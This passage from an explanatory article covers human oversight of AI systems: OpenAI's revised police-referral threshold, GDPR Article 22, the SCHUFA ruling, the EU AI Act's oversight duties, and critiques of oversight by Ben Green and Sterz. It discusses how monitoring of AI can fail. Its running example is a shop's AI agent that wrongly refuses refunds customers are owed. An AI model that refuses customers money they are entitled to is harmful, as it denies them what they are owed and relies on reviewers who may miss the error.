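OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. O'Leary writes that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company makes a referral. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact. Because the attacker had opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the shooting, it promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that ministers had threatened to legislate if the company didn't act quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

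OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure and didn't say how many referrals led to charges, so outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is better. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

In one of the two cases OpenAI cited as evidence of success, a referral led police in Brazil to arrest a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. They held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not he is guilty, both the person deciding on a referral and the police should see the whole conversation.

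The shop should decide in advance who can call the police if a threat appears in a customer chat. It should also log the reviewer's recommendation separately from the final decision, with the name and reasons of anyone who overrules the reviewer. A court would need a record like that to choose between OpenAI's account and the plaintiffs'.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get human intervention,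 express their view and contest the decision. California's right to reach a person, by contrast, doesn't depend on any decision.

Most customer service falls outside Article 22. A wrong answer about opening hours isn't a decision about anybody, and a few dollars of postage would rarely count as a significant effect. Automatically rejecting someone's loan application would fall under the article. The toaster refund is less clear, because refusing money that a customer is legally owed arguably has a legal effect, however small the sum.

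Adding a reviewer doesn't automatically take a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

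That case involved two companies, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when one company's reviewer follows its own AI. But a bank whose staff approve nearly every refusal an AI recommends would be unwise to rely on their signatures to show that people made the decisions. Next-day audits don't change much either, because a refusal the AI agent issued on its own was fully automated when the customer received it.

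The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply to far fewer systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override or ignore their output, and stop them. Under Article 26, companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

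These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but didn't change the oversight requirements, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and says they only give Brussels more time.

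The list includes uses in recruitment, education, biometric identification and migration (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). It also covers creditworthiness checks and the pricing of life and health insurance. An AI agent that answers questions about kitchen appliances isn't on it. But a company could come under the rules without noticing, for example if it uses software that infers a caller's frustration from their voice, or a triage model that also rates the performance of human staff.

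For an ordinary shop, the main duty under the AI Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. That duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Contract and consumer law still apply, and a customer like Moffatt doesn't need either regulation to claim his money back.

### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, a US technology policy researcher, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. The policies then create a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will check it, and blame that person when the system fails.

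Before an institution uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the institution proposes. The public would then have a say in whether the institution goes ahead.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but consider the evidence mixed. They point to studies in which operators caught automated errors, and to research on better ways of dividing the work between people and AI. In one design, the AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks from them. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a set. This doesn't fully answer Green's criticism, since nobody checks the cases in which the AI offers a single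 wrong answer. Sterz and colleagues reply more broadly that laws already demand effective oversight, so it is worth specifying what makes it effective.

Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people can't escape by going elsewhere. His argument also applies to the shop, whose customers can leave but only if they find out that something went wrong. The shop's triage model and reviewers together catch 720 of 1,000 serious failures a month. If managers gave the AI agent ten times as many conversations because "a person reviews it", and hired enough reviewers to keep up, uncorrected failures would rise from 280 to 2,800 a month at the same error rates.

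The shop therefore needs to use reviewers' verdicts to decide whether the AI agent should keep doing a job, as well as to correct its individual mistakes. When a third of its refusals for lateness are wrong, as in the toaster case, it shouldn't be refusing late returns. The shop should set the acceptable error rate before it sees the results, and leave the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on how much the agent saves. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people examining AI companies' safety systems are those who make money from them.
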